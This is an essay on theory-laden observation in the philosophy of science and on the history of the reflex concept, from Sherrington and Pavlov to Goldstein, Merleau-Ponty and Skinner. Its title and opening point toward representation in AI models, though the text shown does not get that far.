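# Theory-laden concepts in early science, from the reflex to representation in AI models

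## What it means for a concept to depend on a theory

A concept is theory-laden when its content, or the way people apply it, depends on accepting some theory. Observations can be theory-laden too. Philosophers of science have argued about this in earnest since the 1950s, because scientists test theories against observations, and a test looks worthless if the observation already depends on the theory being tested. The worry is most serious in early-stage science, where researchers do not yet agree on what the basic units of their field are or what a good explanation would look like. Physiologists and psychologists built such fields around the words "reflex" and "stimulus". Neuroscientists speak of "representations" in the brain, and researchers now apply that word, along with "belief" and "emotion", to the internal states of AI models. In each case people dispute whether researchers who use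 the word are describing something they have found or assuming one account of it.

### A light on a scale

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a classic illustration in an 1894 essay, translated in his *Essays in the History and Philosophy of Science* (1996). A visitor to a laboratory finds a table crowded with a battery, silk-wrapped copper wire, cups of mercury, coils, and a little iron bar that carries a mirror. The experimenter pushes metal pegs into small holes. The bar swings, and the mirror throws a band of light that slides along a scale. The description fits a galvanometer, which uses the movement of a magnet to show an electric current, though Duhem does not name it there. If asked what he is doing, the experimenter will say that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not that he is studying the movements of an iron bar.

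Anyone with decent eyesight can follow the light, but to understand the report, a reader has to accept several things that aren't visible on the table: that something flows through the wire, that the bar's movement tracks it, that the pegs switch known resistances in or out of the circuit, and that resistance is a property the coil keeps from one occasion to the next.

Duhem makes the same point with the work of Regnault, who studied how gases compress. Regnault and his assistants saw one mercury surface level with a mark, another level with the crosshairs of an eyepiece, and a third at a line on a thermometer. They wrote down a volume, a pressure and a temperature. To get the volume, they needed geometry and the mechanics that justifies weighing things on a balance. For the pressure, they needed hydrostatics and a law for how far mercury itself compresses, which rested on disputed questions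 in the theory of elasticity. For the temperature, they needed a definition of temperature and some reason to think that thermometers measure it. Duhem concludes that an experiment in physics always combines observation with interpretation, and that a physicist who tried to report Regnault's experiment without theoretical terms would fill a hopelessly confusing book, if he could do it at all.

The moving light and the resistance fall on opposite sides of a distinction that the logical positivists, a movement of early twentieth-century philosophers, later tried to make exact. As *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) describes it, observational terms, such as "blue" or "hard", stand for things the senses can detect, while theoretical terms, such as "electron", do not. "Correspondence rules" connect the two vocabularies. With these rules, scientists can deduce a sentence about a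 visible greenish-blue from one about an electromagnetic oscillation of a certain frequency, then test the theory by checking the deduced sentence. Carl Hempel wanted such sentences to report facts that any onlooker could confirm, such as a pointer coinciding with a mark on a dial or the clicking of an amplifier attached to a Geiger counter (*Theory and Observation in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009).

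Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, notes that scientists draw the line between observation and inference to suit the experiment at hand. For example, psychologists speak of "observed" reaction times as long as they trust the clock. If someone suspects the clock is broken, it becomes an open question whether anyone has observed a reaction time.

### Three claims under one name

People who call observation theory-laden may be making a claim about perception, about meaning, or about what is worth writing down.

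The claim about perception, that theory changes what a person sees, comes mainly from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. In a passage that Fodor quotes, Hanson writes that the infant and the layman "cannot see what the physicist sees" when they all look at an X-ray tube. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who gave the word "paradigm" its present use, found support in an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and the subjects reported an ordinary red one. The subjects began to say that something looked wrong only after repeated exposures. Kuhn supposed that rival paradigms affect what scientists see in a similar way, so that two chemists with different theories of burning would have different visual experiences of the same flame.

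Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend also claimed that the theory a scientist accepts fixes what the scientist's observation words mean. If one investigator thinks of heat as a fluid called caloric and another thinks of it as the motion of molecules, then on this view they mean different things when they write "temperature" in their notebooks. Feyerabend thought that an observation sentence could contain a great deal of theory. In an example of his that Bogen and Woodward cite, a sentence about observing light of a certain wavelength may report the relative velocity of the observer and the source. This view of meaning leads easily to the thesis that rival theories are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure by which to compare them. Votsis, in *Perception and Observation Unladened*, traces that thesis to the debate over theory-ladenness.

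The remaining claim is that a theory influences which observations people select. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian, who thinks the stone is struggling to fall, measures its weight, its starting height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo, who treats the swing as part of a circle, measures the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Neither misperceives anything, but they collect different data. No records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments exist, so this remains a thought experiment. Arthur Worthington provides a real case. In 1875 he began to study the splashes of falling drops by strobe light, and he drew them from memory as evenly rayed stars. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to see irregular splashes. He then went back to his old drawings and found irregular splashes that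 he had drawn but dismissed as accidents.

The claims need separate treatment because solving the problem one describes may not solve another. For example, a camera helped Worthington, but it would not help two physicists who mean different things by "temperature".

### Three meanings of "objective"

Those who defend observation usually want to call it objective, but that word is ambiguous, as an eighteenth-century test for air quality described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Joseph Priestley ran a gas into a graduated tube over water, noted the level, added "nitrous air" (nitric oxide) and read the level again. He took the change as a measure of how much phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, the gas contained. Antoine Lavoisier learned the test from Priestley. After abandoning phlogiston, he still reported the same water levels, but he took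 the change to show how much free oxygen was present.

In one sense, a description is objective when observers agree on it. The best descriptions of this kind are publicly checkable, meaning that different observers can follow a stated procedure and independently confirm or reject them. A report of the water level easily meets this standard, and so does "this air is rich in phlogiston", as long as everyone in the room accepts Priestley's theory.

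A more demanding sense requires evidence to be independent of the theory it is used to test, meaning that neither collecting nor interpreting the evidence assumes that theory. The water level also meets this requirement, since neither chemist needs his view of combustion to read it. Even if many people agree on the phlogiston reading, it fails because it assumes the disputed theory.

In the strictest sense, a description is objective if it marks a division that exists whether or not anyone describes it. "Rich in phlogiston" does not meet this standard because phlogiston does not exist. Yet Priestley's test did sort gases by a real difference, their oxygen content. A procedure can therefore find a real division even when the term attached to it misdescribes that division. Critics and defenders of a term like "representation" can easily overlook this possibility.

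### The argument from circularity

The best-known argument against objective testing is aimed at independence. Hanson, Kuhn and Feyerabend each suggested that nobody can use evidence to test a theory without a prior commitment to that very theory. Premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

1. Scientists test a theory by comparing what it predicts with reports of what they observe.
2. Every such report depends on some theory, which affects what the observer perceives, what the words mean or what the observer bothers to record.
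3. In important disputes, the theory behind the report is the theory under test, or the larger framework to which it belongs.
4. A report that depends on a theory cannot count for or against that theory.
5. So, in important disputes, observation cannot test the theory.

The fourth premise is the weakest as it stands. When Robert Millikan measured the charge on oil drops, he assumed that electric charge comes in equal units, and he used that assumption to plan his measurements and describe his results. As the philosopher James Woodward points out, his measurements could still have contradicted this assumption. The design left open the possibility of finding charges with no common unit.

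Ronald Laymon makes a related point about the Michelson–Morley experiment, which compared the travel of light along two perpendicular arms to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Whether the arms contract as they move became part of the dispute. Michelson assumed that they do not, but he could equally have assumed that they do when he determined their length, because the predicted result was the same at the precision that mattered.

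A test of a theory can therefore rely on that theory without harm, so long as the theory does not guarantee the result. This turns a sweeping argument into a question about particular cases, and a good critic of a concept needs to show how using the concept could have biased the evidence in its favour.

### How a concept shapes the evidence for itself

In *Carving joints into nature*, the cognitive scientists Dubova and Goldstone (2023) propose several ways this can happen without anyone intending it. They treat "concept-laden" and "theory-laden" as interchangeable.

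A concept makes the things that fall under it seem more alike, and the things on either side of its boundary more different. Trained musicians notice the difference between a major and a minor interval more readily than an equally large physical difference between two major ones. In science, the way work is organised can cause the same distortion. Researchers seldom run studies to look for differences inside an accepted category. In depression research, scientists and clinicians have used several rating scales interchangeably and filed all the results under "major depressive disorder", although the scales in one comparison shared only 12% of their symptoms. Specialists in schizophrenia and specialists in attention deficit disorder, meanwhile, exchange little information, and a study that belongs to neither tradition is hard to publish, so cases that fall between the categories are left out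 of the published record.

A concept also determines which features researchers measure precisely and which they neglect. A study of fear may record or analyse only the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, because earlier work tied fear to it. Researchers study perception and attention with different tasks, which makes the data hard to combine. Anyone who later suspects that the boundary between the two is in the wrong place will find little data that covers both.

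Concepts also serve as units in experiments, so they determine in advance which experiments count as repetitions of each other. Until chemists widely recognised the importance of isotopes in the 1940s, they treated all atoms of an element as the same ingredient in a reaction, regardless of how many neutrons the atoms had. A psychologist who raises "attention load" in two quite different ways may likewise count both as the same manipulation.

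Finally, classification can change the things classified. Patients diagnosed with hysteria saw the same doctors, received the same treatments and learned from each other what hysteria was. When doctors broke up the category, the patients no longer had these experiences in common. This effect is strongest in people, but Dubova and Goldstone extend it to chemistry, where researchers synthesised some very short-lived superheavy elements because the periodic table had empty places for them.

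These influences can form a vicious circle, in which a concept shapes the data, the data fit the concept, and scientists grow more confident in both. The circle can also be benign. For example, the periodic table may have delayed the recognition of isotopes and noble gases because they did not fit it, or it may have led chemists to the experiments that revealed them, after which the chemists revised the table. Dubova and Goldstone think both readings are possible, and that in historical cases people can usually tell a vicious circle from a benign one only in hindsight.

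They offer these as candidate mechanisms, supported by perception experiments and episodes from the history of science, and they do not estimate how much any single concept has distorted the research on it. A critic who cites them has shown that a concept could have biased a result, but still has to show how it did so. The list does establish that most of the trouble lies in what researchers compare, measure and publish rather than in what they see, so even a successful defence of perception would leave most of it in place.

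### Is perception insulated from belief?

The longest-running exchange in this debate is about perception. Fodor starts from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. People who measure the lines believe they are equal, but the lines still look unequal. Fodor asks why this belief has no effect if beliefs saturate perception.

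Fodor accepts that perception involves a sort of inference. The light that reaches the eye is compatible with many different scenes, so the visual system fills in the rest from assumptions about corners, edges and distance. But the argument from theory-ladenness requires perception to have access to all of a person's background beliefs, or at least to arbitrarily many of them, including scientific theories. Fodor thinks perception works through modules, mental mechanisms that draw on a small, fixed stock of assumptions and have no access to the person's other beliefs. Two scientists with opposed theories may therefore see the world in the same way, as long as their theories stay outside the modules. He expects "red" but not "proton" to turn out to be an observational term by this standard.

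Fodor openly accepts that, on his view, only how things look is theory-neutral. The beliefs a person forms after looking draw on everything the person knows, so they are not theory-neutral. He still thinks the neutrality of how things look matters, because it explains why scientists often notice that the predictions of their favourite theory have failed. He thinks Hanson's view leaves this obscure.

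Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, answers Fodor on two levels. Even if Fodor is right about the modules, all human beings share built-in assumptions about the world, and those assumptions may be false. For Churchland, an observation is theory-neutral only if its truth does not depend on any general empirical assumption, and building an assumption in does not remove that dependence. Fodor's modules would therefore guarantee only that people agree, which Churchland calls "a universal dogmatism". The objection is fair, and it separates two senses of "objective" that are easy to confuse, since observers may agree because they share an assumption, and their agreement is no reason to trust it.

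Churchland also doubts that the modules are closed. People can learn to flip the duck-rabbit figure at will. Volunteers who wear lenses that invert their vision are badly disoriented at first, but the inversion is said to fade after a week or so of ordinary activity, and they are similarly disoriented for a while after taking the lenses off. Musicians learn to hear a chord as a chord of a certain type. Fodor could object that practice, not belief, produced these changes. Churchland accepts that description but replies that Kuhn had in mind a long apprenticeship, and that nobody ever claimed a scientist's perception changes on the day the scientist adopts a theory.

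Churchland's argument about meaning is more general. Any judgment applies concepts, and a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of beliefs. Any such network amounts to a theory, at least about what kinds of thing there are and how they are related, so any observation judgment presupposes a theory. He imagines a community whose members grow up with the caloric theory of heat. Where we touch a kettle and feel that it is hot, they feel that its caloric pressure is high. They know that lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold. The illusion persists even when they know how it works, so a local philosopher concludes that the perception of caloric is theory-neutral. The philosopher is plainly wrong, and Churchland thinks Fodor reasons in the same way.

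Fodor had resisted the premise about networks. He argued that a word such as "white" may mean what it does partly because of its causal connection with white things, and that a word can have such a connection whatever other sentences the speaker accepts. That dispute remains open, but even if Churchland is right, he has established only the second premise of the circularity argument, that every observation presupposes some theory. A believer in caloric and a believer in molecular motion disagree about what they feel when they touch the kettle. They can still agree on where the mercury stands in a thermometer without relying on either theory of heat.

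Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, try to settle the matter by asking when theory affects perception strongly. They give Fodor the Müller-Lyer illusion and then list experiments that go the other way. In one, people who had first seen a clear picture of an old woman nearly all saw an old woman in an ambiguous drawing, while people who had first seen a young woman saw a young one. In another, a series of animal pictures with no rat among them was enough to shift how people saw a figure that could be either a rat or a man. Richard Gunstone and Richard White dropped an iron ball and a plastic ball in front of first-year college students. Those who expected the heavier ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it had. (The students wrote down their observations, so the study cannot fully separate what they saw from what they were willing to report.)

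In all these cases the stimulus was ambiguous or degraded, or the judgment was hard. Brewer and Lambert argue that this is the general rule, and that a strong signal overrides expectation. Two episodes from the history of science fit their claim. Galileo, who had already found moons around Jupiter, looked at Saturn through his weak telescope and drew it with a moon on each side. For about fifty years astronomers drew Saturn with moons or handles, and none drew rings. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which observers detected by judging slight changes in a spark's activity. Some 100 scientists published over 300 papers on N-rays, which do not exist. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and disturbed the apparatus so that there could have been no N-rays to detect, but the observers still reported them. Wood's check did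 not require anyone to accept a rival theory of radiation.

Brewer and Lambert think that theory influences the interpretation of data much more than it influences perception, and that this is the strongest ground for relativism. In one of Brewer's studies, people who had read that dinosaurs were either warm-blooded or cold-blooded found a piece of evidence more believable when it fitted the theory they had read. Here too, more evidence narrows the choice. When palaeontologists had only a few bones of *Iguanodon*, they could reconstruct it as something like an iguana, and later reconstructions resembled a rhinoceros and then a kangaroo. Nearly complete skeletons ruled out the iguana. This is reassuring about mature sciences, but a young field often has as little evidence as those palaeontologists had at first, and by Brewer and Lambert's own rule, theory has the most influence when evidence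 is limited.

### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward think the debate over perception is largely irrelevant, because the argument starts by assuming that scientists compare theories with what they observe, and for the most part they do not.

Their example is the melting point of lead. A chemist who measures it many times with the same good thermometer gets slightly different readings, which are the data. Each reading depends on the purity of the sample, the gap between metal and sensor, when the observer notices the melting, and many other small causes, so no theory of lead could predict any one of them. The chemist assumes that the small errors are independent, roughly equal in size, as likely to push the reading up as down, and additive. If so, the readings will form a bell-shaped distribution, and their mean will be a good estimate of the true value. The chemist then reports, say,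 327.5 degrees Celsius, give or take 0.1. That is a claim about a phenomenon, a stable feature of the world that we can expect a theory of molecular structure to explain. Nobody has seen the true melting point, and it may not match any of the readings.

The same goes for physicists who detect neutrinos from the sun by looking at marks on a screen. Their training may well affect how the marks look to them, as Kuhn would say, but it doesn't let them see a neutrino. The useful question is whether the marks are reliable evidence, and scientists answer it with controls, repetition and statistics, without needing a general theory of seeing.

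This makes Hanson's claim much less troubling. It helps less with the problem of selection, because the step from data to phenomenon also requires assumptions. To average the readings for lead, the chemist must already take them to be repeated measurements of one quantity. Nobody disputes that for lead, but in a field without agreed units, people may dispute whether two results are noisy readings of one thing or decent readings of two. Researchers could pool scores from all the depression scales, for example, and obtain a stable average, but the stability would not show that there was one condition behind it. Bogen and Woodward remark that a discipline which tries to explain what it directly observes is usually at a "relatively naive and primitive stage". That may be so, but the remark leaves open how such a discipline is to identify its phenomena in the first place.

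### Evidence that rests on a different theory

The reply to the critics that has lasted best concedes nearly all of their case, even that every observation depends on some theory. The philosopher Peter Kosso argued in the late 1980s that it matters which theory the observation depends on. If that theory is independent of the theory under test, the test is not circular, and the evidence can count against the tested theory as easily as for it. Ian Hacking builds a similar condition into his account of observation. As Bogen and Woodward report it, the process that extracts the information must be sufficiently independent of the theory that the observation is used to test.

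Duhem's instruments are a good example. A physiologist who connects a galvanometer to a nerve relies on electrodynamics, which is neutral between rival theories of nerves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neuroscientists who disagreed about whether nerve impulses consist of electrical currents could still measure the same electrical quantities and agree on what "voltage" and "resistance" meant.

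Independence protects against circularity but not against error, as an example in Duhem's essay shows. Franz Neumann had held that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce fringes. He built the arrangement, found no such fringes, and declared Neumann refuted. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by taking brightness to measure the average potential energy instead. Duhem concludes that experiments test groups of hypotheses, and that a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis in the group is wrong. A borrowed theory therefore helps only as far as people have separate grounds to trust it. Agreement between several methods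 that rest on different assumptions is better still, because the methods are unlikely to err in the same direction.

Sometimes even physicists cannot get evidence that is independent of the theory they are testing. Astronomers who detect gravitational waves from colliding black holes use models based on general relativity to extract the signal, and then want to use the signal to test general relativity under conditions in which it had hardly been tested. Jamee Elder describes how they deal with this problem. They subtract the modelled signal and check that only noise remains. They also estimate the properties of the black holes separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and check whether the estimates match. In 2025 Elder and Juliusz Doboszewski generalised this approach into five strategies: finding independent evidence; weakening the assumptions to see how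 much the result changes; comparing the data with specific rival theories; looking for effects that a whole range of rivals would produce; and adding adjustable parameters to represent rivals nobody has yet worked out. Only the first is Kosso's remedy, and the other four are ways to continue testing without independent evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its January 2026 revision, treats these cases as typical of the current debate. Philosophers have mostly given up the search for a pure observation language, and many now ask what harm the assumptions behind a measurement do if they are correct. A number in a notebook is no use to anyone who cannot recognise it as a patient's temperature. The entry recommends examining the relation between assumption and result case by case, and recording how the data were produced so that later researchers can remove assumptions they no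 longer share. Modern geophysicists have done something similar with Babylonian eclipse records, which observers kept for astrology and which now help explain why the day is getting longer.

This is sensible, and it refutes the general argument from circularity. But the entry's worked examples of harmless circularity all come from physics, where researchers have a precise theory to vary and instruments they trust. Researchers in a young field have much less precise theories and far fewer trusted instruments.

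Duhem thought that young sciences had the easier task. His example is a physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal cord carry the nerves for movement. The physiologist cuts one, expects part of the animal's body to lose movement but keep sensation, and must then record every movement, including any that contradicts his theory. In a science so close to common sense, Duhem says, the record of experimental facts is an exact image of what happened. He kept this view in his later book, translated as *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954), where he says that such sciences compare theory and fact by very simple rules.

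He is right that one can record a quiver without a theory of the spinal cord. The difficulty is in classifying the quiver as a reflex, a response, or a mere side effect of the surgery, and no instrument borrowed from physics will help with that. A galvanometer can show, independently of any physiological theory, that a current passed along a nerve. But whether the current was a signal, and of what, is a question in the young field's own vocabulary, and only people who already use that vocabulary have methods for answering it. They can agree on an operational definition, which ties a term to a procedure for deciding whether it applies, but if they took the procedure from the disputed theory, the definition won't be independent of that theory. The strategies from gravitational-wave astronomy are not much help either, since most of them need rival theories definite enough to compare with the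 data, or at least one theory definite enough to vary.

Scientists can still make progress in this position. The people who first tried to build a scale of true temperature had no standard to check it against, because any candidate standard was another thermometer. According to Dubova and Goldstone, these researchers explored different scales and looked for useful properties, such as stable calibration points, while others developed the theory of heat. Each effort corrected the other, and together they resolved part of the difficulty, although neither was secure enough at the start to test the other.

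## The reflex as a supposed unit of behaviour

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the leg kicks. The Nature Institute's *Seeing Things Right-Side Up* quotes a college textbook's explanation of the kick. The tap stretches the tendon, which excites a sensory nerve cell whose end wraps around a fibre of the thigh muscle. That cell carries an impulse to the spinal cord and passes it to motor nerve cells. Their impulses travel back to the thigh and make the muscle contract, which extends the leg. Physiologists call the whole path a reflex arc.

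The British physiologist Charles Sherrington gave the idea its classic form in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906). He divided the reflex arc into a receptor, where the reaction starts; a conductor made of at least two nerve cells; and an effector, the muscle or gland that responds. The stimulus triggers the movement but often supplies far less energy than the movement uses, and the rest comes from chemical energy stored in the body. An amoeba also reacts to touch, but Sherrington preferred not to call this a reflex because the same living matter receives the stimulus, passes the change along and moves.

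In the knee-jerk reflex, observers can see the tap and the kick but must infer the arc that connects them. Physiologists first traced the arc by damaging it. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish physician Robert Whytt found that such reactions disappear when the spinal cord is destroyed, and he concluded that the connection between the nerves must lie in the cord or the brain. The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1931), in *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior*, points out that researchers must always notice that a response follows a stimulus before they can look for the structures whose loss abolishes it.

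### The programme of Loeb and Pavlov

The concept of the reflex covers the knee jerk, the blink and similar reactions, but in the first decades of the twentieth century some scientists tried to extend it to everything an animal does. The philosopher Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, takes Jacques Loeb and Ivan Pavlov as the leading examples. Loeb, who worked mainly on invertebrates, opened a 1900 book by stating that to understand a complicated phenomenon, one must break it down into simple elements. He thought the elements in the nervous system were reflexes, such as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light.

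Pavlov came to the same view by studying digestion. He could trace much of a dog's secretion to mechanical or chemical changes acting on the glands, but he could not control a large part of it, which physiologists called "psychic". He looked for the events that came before this secretion and found stimuli that had taken the place of food. He therefore recognised two kinds of reflex. An unconditioned reflex, such as salivating at food, exists from birth and survives the removal of the cerebral cortex. A conditioned reflex is learned, as when a dog comes to salivate at the ticking of a metronome that regularly accompanies food. Pavlov held that these two kinds account for all action and posited no higher mental structure to control them.

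Other researchers were soon making similar claims. In *The Psychology of Reflex Action* (1922), Kantor reported a growing view that all psychological facts develop out of reflex action. In 1929 Clark Hull and H. D. Baernstein proposed to test the idea by building a machine with conditioned reflexes and seeing how much it could learn. Sherrington was more cautious. He thought evolution had compounded reflexes into walking, running and leaping, but he never extended this to all of mental life.

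The programme's central claim was that certain pairs of stimulus and response keep the same character whatever else the animal is doing, and that complex behaviour is made of these pairs. To find them, researchers studied simple animals, or dogs and cats whose cortex or whole brain they had removed. They assumed that the intact animal had the same reflexes, though other reflexes, and inhibition from the brain, might mask them. Little was then known about what happens inside the brain. In 1915 the physiologist Theodore Hough asked an audience of American scientists whether the cortex contained nothing more than the typical reflex "raised to the nth power of complexity", and admitted he was not sure.

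The assumption about masking makes the claim hard to test. If an expected reflex does not appear in a healthy animal, a defender can always reply that the reflex is present but masked.

### Pavlov's isolation chamber

Pavlov experimented on dogs with intact brains, so he had to deal with the masking another way. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes, he complains that even a dog alone in a closed room is in a constantly changing environment. Someone walking past, voices next door, a slammed door, a van shaking the building or a shadow crossing the window could disturb the cerebral hemispheres and spoil the experiment. He therefore had a laboratory built in Petrograd where each dog was isolated from other dogs and from the experimenter, and received, as far as possible, only the stimuli he chose.

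Skinner admired this arrangement. He thought that putting a dog in a dark room isolated a reflex from visual influences as well as surgically blinding the dog would, with much less risk of unknown side effects.

Scientists can have good reason to isolate what they study. Chemists, for example, purify lead before they measure its melting point, and they can put the impurities back and predict the result. To justify the chamber in the same way, Pavlov would have needed to show that the conditioned reflex stays the same when the footsteps and voices return, or that it changes in ways he could predict. Otherwise the concept of the conditioned reflex may be context-bound, meaning that it applies reliably only under the conditions in which Pavlov formed it.

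### Reflexes that vary

The simplest reflexes were less constant than the programme required. The German neurologist Kurt Goldstein collected the evidence in *The Organism* (1934), partly from researchers who supported the theory. The knee jerk changes with the patient's posture and focus of attention. Conditioned reflexes are even less constant. Pavlov reported that after many repetitions of the experiments, two of his dogs fell into a sort of hypnotic state and stopped responding as expected to either the conditioned or the unconditioned stimulus.

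Sherrington's scratch reflex is the most instructive case because he studied it so closely. He worked with "spinal" dogs, in which he had cut the connection between the brain and the spinal cord. When he rubbed or tickled the skin behind the shoulder, the hind leg on that side scratched about four times a second. According to Chirimuuta, Sherrington's results show that both the area of skin that triggers the reflex and the kind of response it produces change from day to day. However, Sherrington also reports that the sensitive areas usually remain more sensitive than the others by about the same ratio, even though the strength of stimulus needed at any one spot may change from one day to the next.

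He also found that the leg's movement varies slightly. The foot reaches further forward when the irritation is further forward, so he says that "the scratch-reflex" is strictly the name of a group of similar reflexes. Two stimuli several centimetres apart can together produce scratching even when each is too weak to have any effect alone. In monkeys, the effect of circumstances was even more striking. Exciting a certain nerve root in the neck usually straightened the elbow if he had just excited the first thoracic root, lower down, but usually bent it if he had just excited the sixth cervical root, higher up.

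These results show that the stimulus alone does not determine the response, not that the response is random. An older controversy suggests why a defender of the reflex might not be worried. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger noticed that a spinal frog moved its leg in different ways even when he held the stimulus constant, and he inferred that there must be a mind in the spinal cord. According to Skinner, Jakob von Uexküll and Rudolf Magnus later traced such variations to further stimuli from the animal's own posture. Once the variations were predictable, explaining them no longer required a spinal mind.

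That answer saves the lawfulness of the frog's behaviour, but it gives up the simple response that stays the same from one setting to the next, and only such a response could serve as the programme's element. If the movement depends on the posture of the whole body, the constant is a law relating the movement to many conditions at once. Goldstein made nearly the same point when he wrote that the variable responses are just as constant as the others, provided one takes all their causes into account.

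### Goldstein and Merleau-Ponty

Goldstein objected to how followers of the programme, called reflexologists, decided which responses were basic, not to causal explanation itself. They treated the steady response of an isolated or operated animal as the normal reflex, and everything else as a modification of it by inhibition, facilitation, muscle tension and other factors. Goldstein saw no justification for this ranking except that the researchers had started from those experiments. Gurwitsch (2010), in *Goldstein's conception of biological science*, sets out the reasoning Goldstein opposed: a researcher can establish that an elementary mechanism exists only by excluding the influence of the others, so the response to an isolated stimulus comes to count as the elementary phenomenon of life. The method thus partly determines the conclusion. Dubova and Goldstone describe this kind of circularity,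 in which researchers select data using a concept that those data then support.

Goldstein called the simple reflex an expression of "experimentally produced injury". He noted that the leg reflexes of an operated animal look quite unlike the flowing movements of a healthy one walking over familiar ground, and he suspected that many physiologists missed the difference because they never worked with intact animals. Pavlov's dogs were not injured, but they lived under equally odd conditions. Goldstein argued that animals outside human control hardly ever meet two stimuli paired so exactly and so often. He concluded that Pavlov's experiments reveal much more about how people train animals than about how animals learn in the wild.

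Injury cannot be the whole explanation, since Loeb's own examples, the blink and the narrowing pupil, occur in healthy people. The complaint about artificial conditions is better founded, and Sherrington partly concedes it. He used electric shocks in much of his work because he could control their strength and timing, but he observed that electricity is never the natural stimulus for any receptor and found it rather surprising that it worked so well. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings raised the same difficulty against Loeb, who had tried to explain ordinary movement partly by how small organisms respond to electric currents, which they do not meet where they live.

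The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty drew on Goldstein in *The Structure of Behavior* (1942), but reached a more moderate verdict. He thought that the reflex exists, as a "very special case of behavior" that appears under certain conditions. He denied that we could use it to understand other behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* gives one of his examples. A child who burns a hand on a stove pulls it away violently, but learns to be careful near stoves, which is a different movement with the same purpose. If learning only attached an old response to a new stimulus, as in Pavlov's account, the child should learn to jerk the hand back.

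According to Chirimuuta, Merleau-Ponty also accused the reflexologists of protecting their theory by invoking inhibition whenever the usual stimulus failed to produce the usual response, with no separate evidence that inhibition had occurred. The historian of psychology Franklin Fearing noticed a similar habit in Pavlov's vocabulary. Pavlov attributed a dog's restlessness in its harness to a "freedom reflex" and its curiosity to a "what-is-it reflex", terms that simplified the description but did not explain the behaviour.

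Merleau-Ponty's objection damages some appeals to inhibition more than others. Sherrington could produce inhibition at will. When he stimulated a dog's left shoulder, its left hind leg scratched. If he also stimulated the right hind foot, the scratching stopped, even though he was still stimulating the shoulder, and it returned when he left the foot alone. He controlled the cause of the inhibition and could name it in advance. The objection holds when a well-trained dog fails to salivate and the experimenter attributes this to inhibition afterwards, without being able to identify such a cause.

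### Sherrington's "convenient" fiction

Sherrington had anticipated the complaint that nobody ever sees a simple reflex. He wrote that all parts of the nervous system are connected and that probably none of them ever reacts without affecting others. He therefore called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction". Physiologists can work out how the components of a complicated reaction combine by treating each one as if it occurred alone.

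Scientists often use fictions of this sort, and a reasonable test is whether they can put back what the fiction leaves out and still understand what happens. Sherrington did this rather well for the spinal dog. Each muscle is controlled by a set of motor nerve cells, which he called the "final common path" because reflexes from all over the body share it. Some reflexes use the path in compatible ways and strengthen each other. Others compete for it, and one displaces the other. This explains why stimulating a foot stops the scratching, and why the monkey's elbow bends or straightens but does not do both at once.

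Sherrington's success depended on studying the spinal cord without the brain. He remarks that two weak reflexes, one in the tail and one in the leg, may not affect each other in a spinal dog, but that this is no evidence that the same would hold in an animal with its brain intact. He estimated that in humans the incoming nerve fibres outnumber the outgoing ones by about five to one, so a great many influences converge on every movement, and the longer routes pass through the brain. The simple reflex is a useful fiction for analysing a spinal animal. Sherrington left open whether it also helps with a whole animal, whereas Loeb and Pavlov had assumed that it does.

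Merleau-Ponty found it paradoxical to keep the reflex arc in theory while being unable to apply it anywhere in fact. He also thought that Sherrington's categories did not suit the coordination Sherrington himself had discovered. The first criticism is too strong, given how much Sherrington explained with the arc. The second is fairer, because Sherrington's explanations rely mostly on competition between reflexes, which cannot occur in an isolated reflex.

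### Skinner's observed correlation

Skinner's defence is more radical, because he gives up the idea that the fiction approximates anything. He defines a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. He regards the rest of the traditional definition, that reflexes are involuntary, unconscious and unlearned, as a leftover from old beliefs about the soul. He blames this on the English physiologist Marshall Hall, who cut the head off a newt in the 1830s and saw that the body still moved when he stimulated it. Skinner says Hall was right about the body but had no grounds for supposing that there was a different source of movement in the head. Hall called a movement voluntary when he could find no stimulus for it, so his distinction between voluntary and reflex movement depended on which stimuli he had managed to find.

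Skinner then considers the flexion reflex, in which a dog draws up its leg after a shock to the foot, and asks what this reflex is. The direction and extent of the movement vary with the position of the trunk and with whether the opposite leg has support. A definition that includes all such conditions applies only to one experiment. Cutting away more of the nervous system may remove the variation, but nobody can be sure that a different operation would have left the same reflex behind. One can also average over many trials, but the average depends on which trials one includes. Skinner concludes that there is no flexion reflex apart from the observations, and that it is pointless to ask whether behaviour is a sum of such units.

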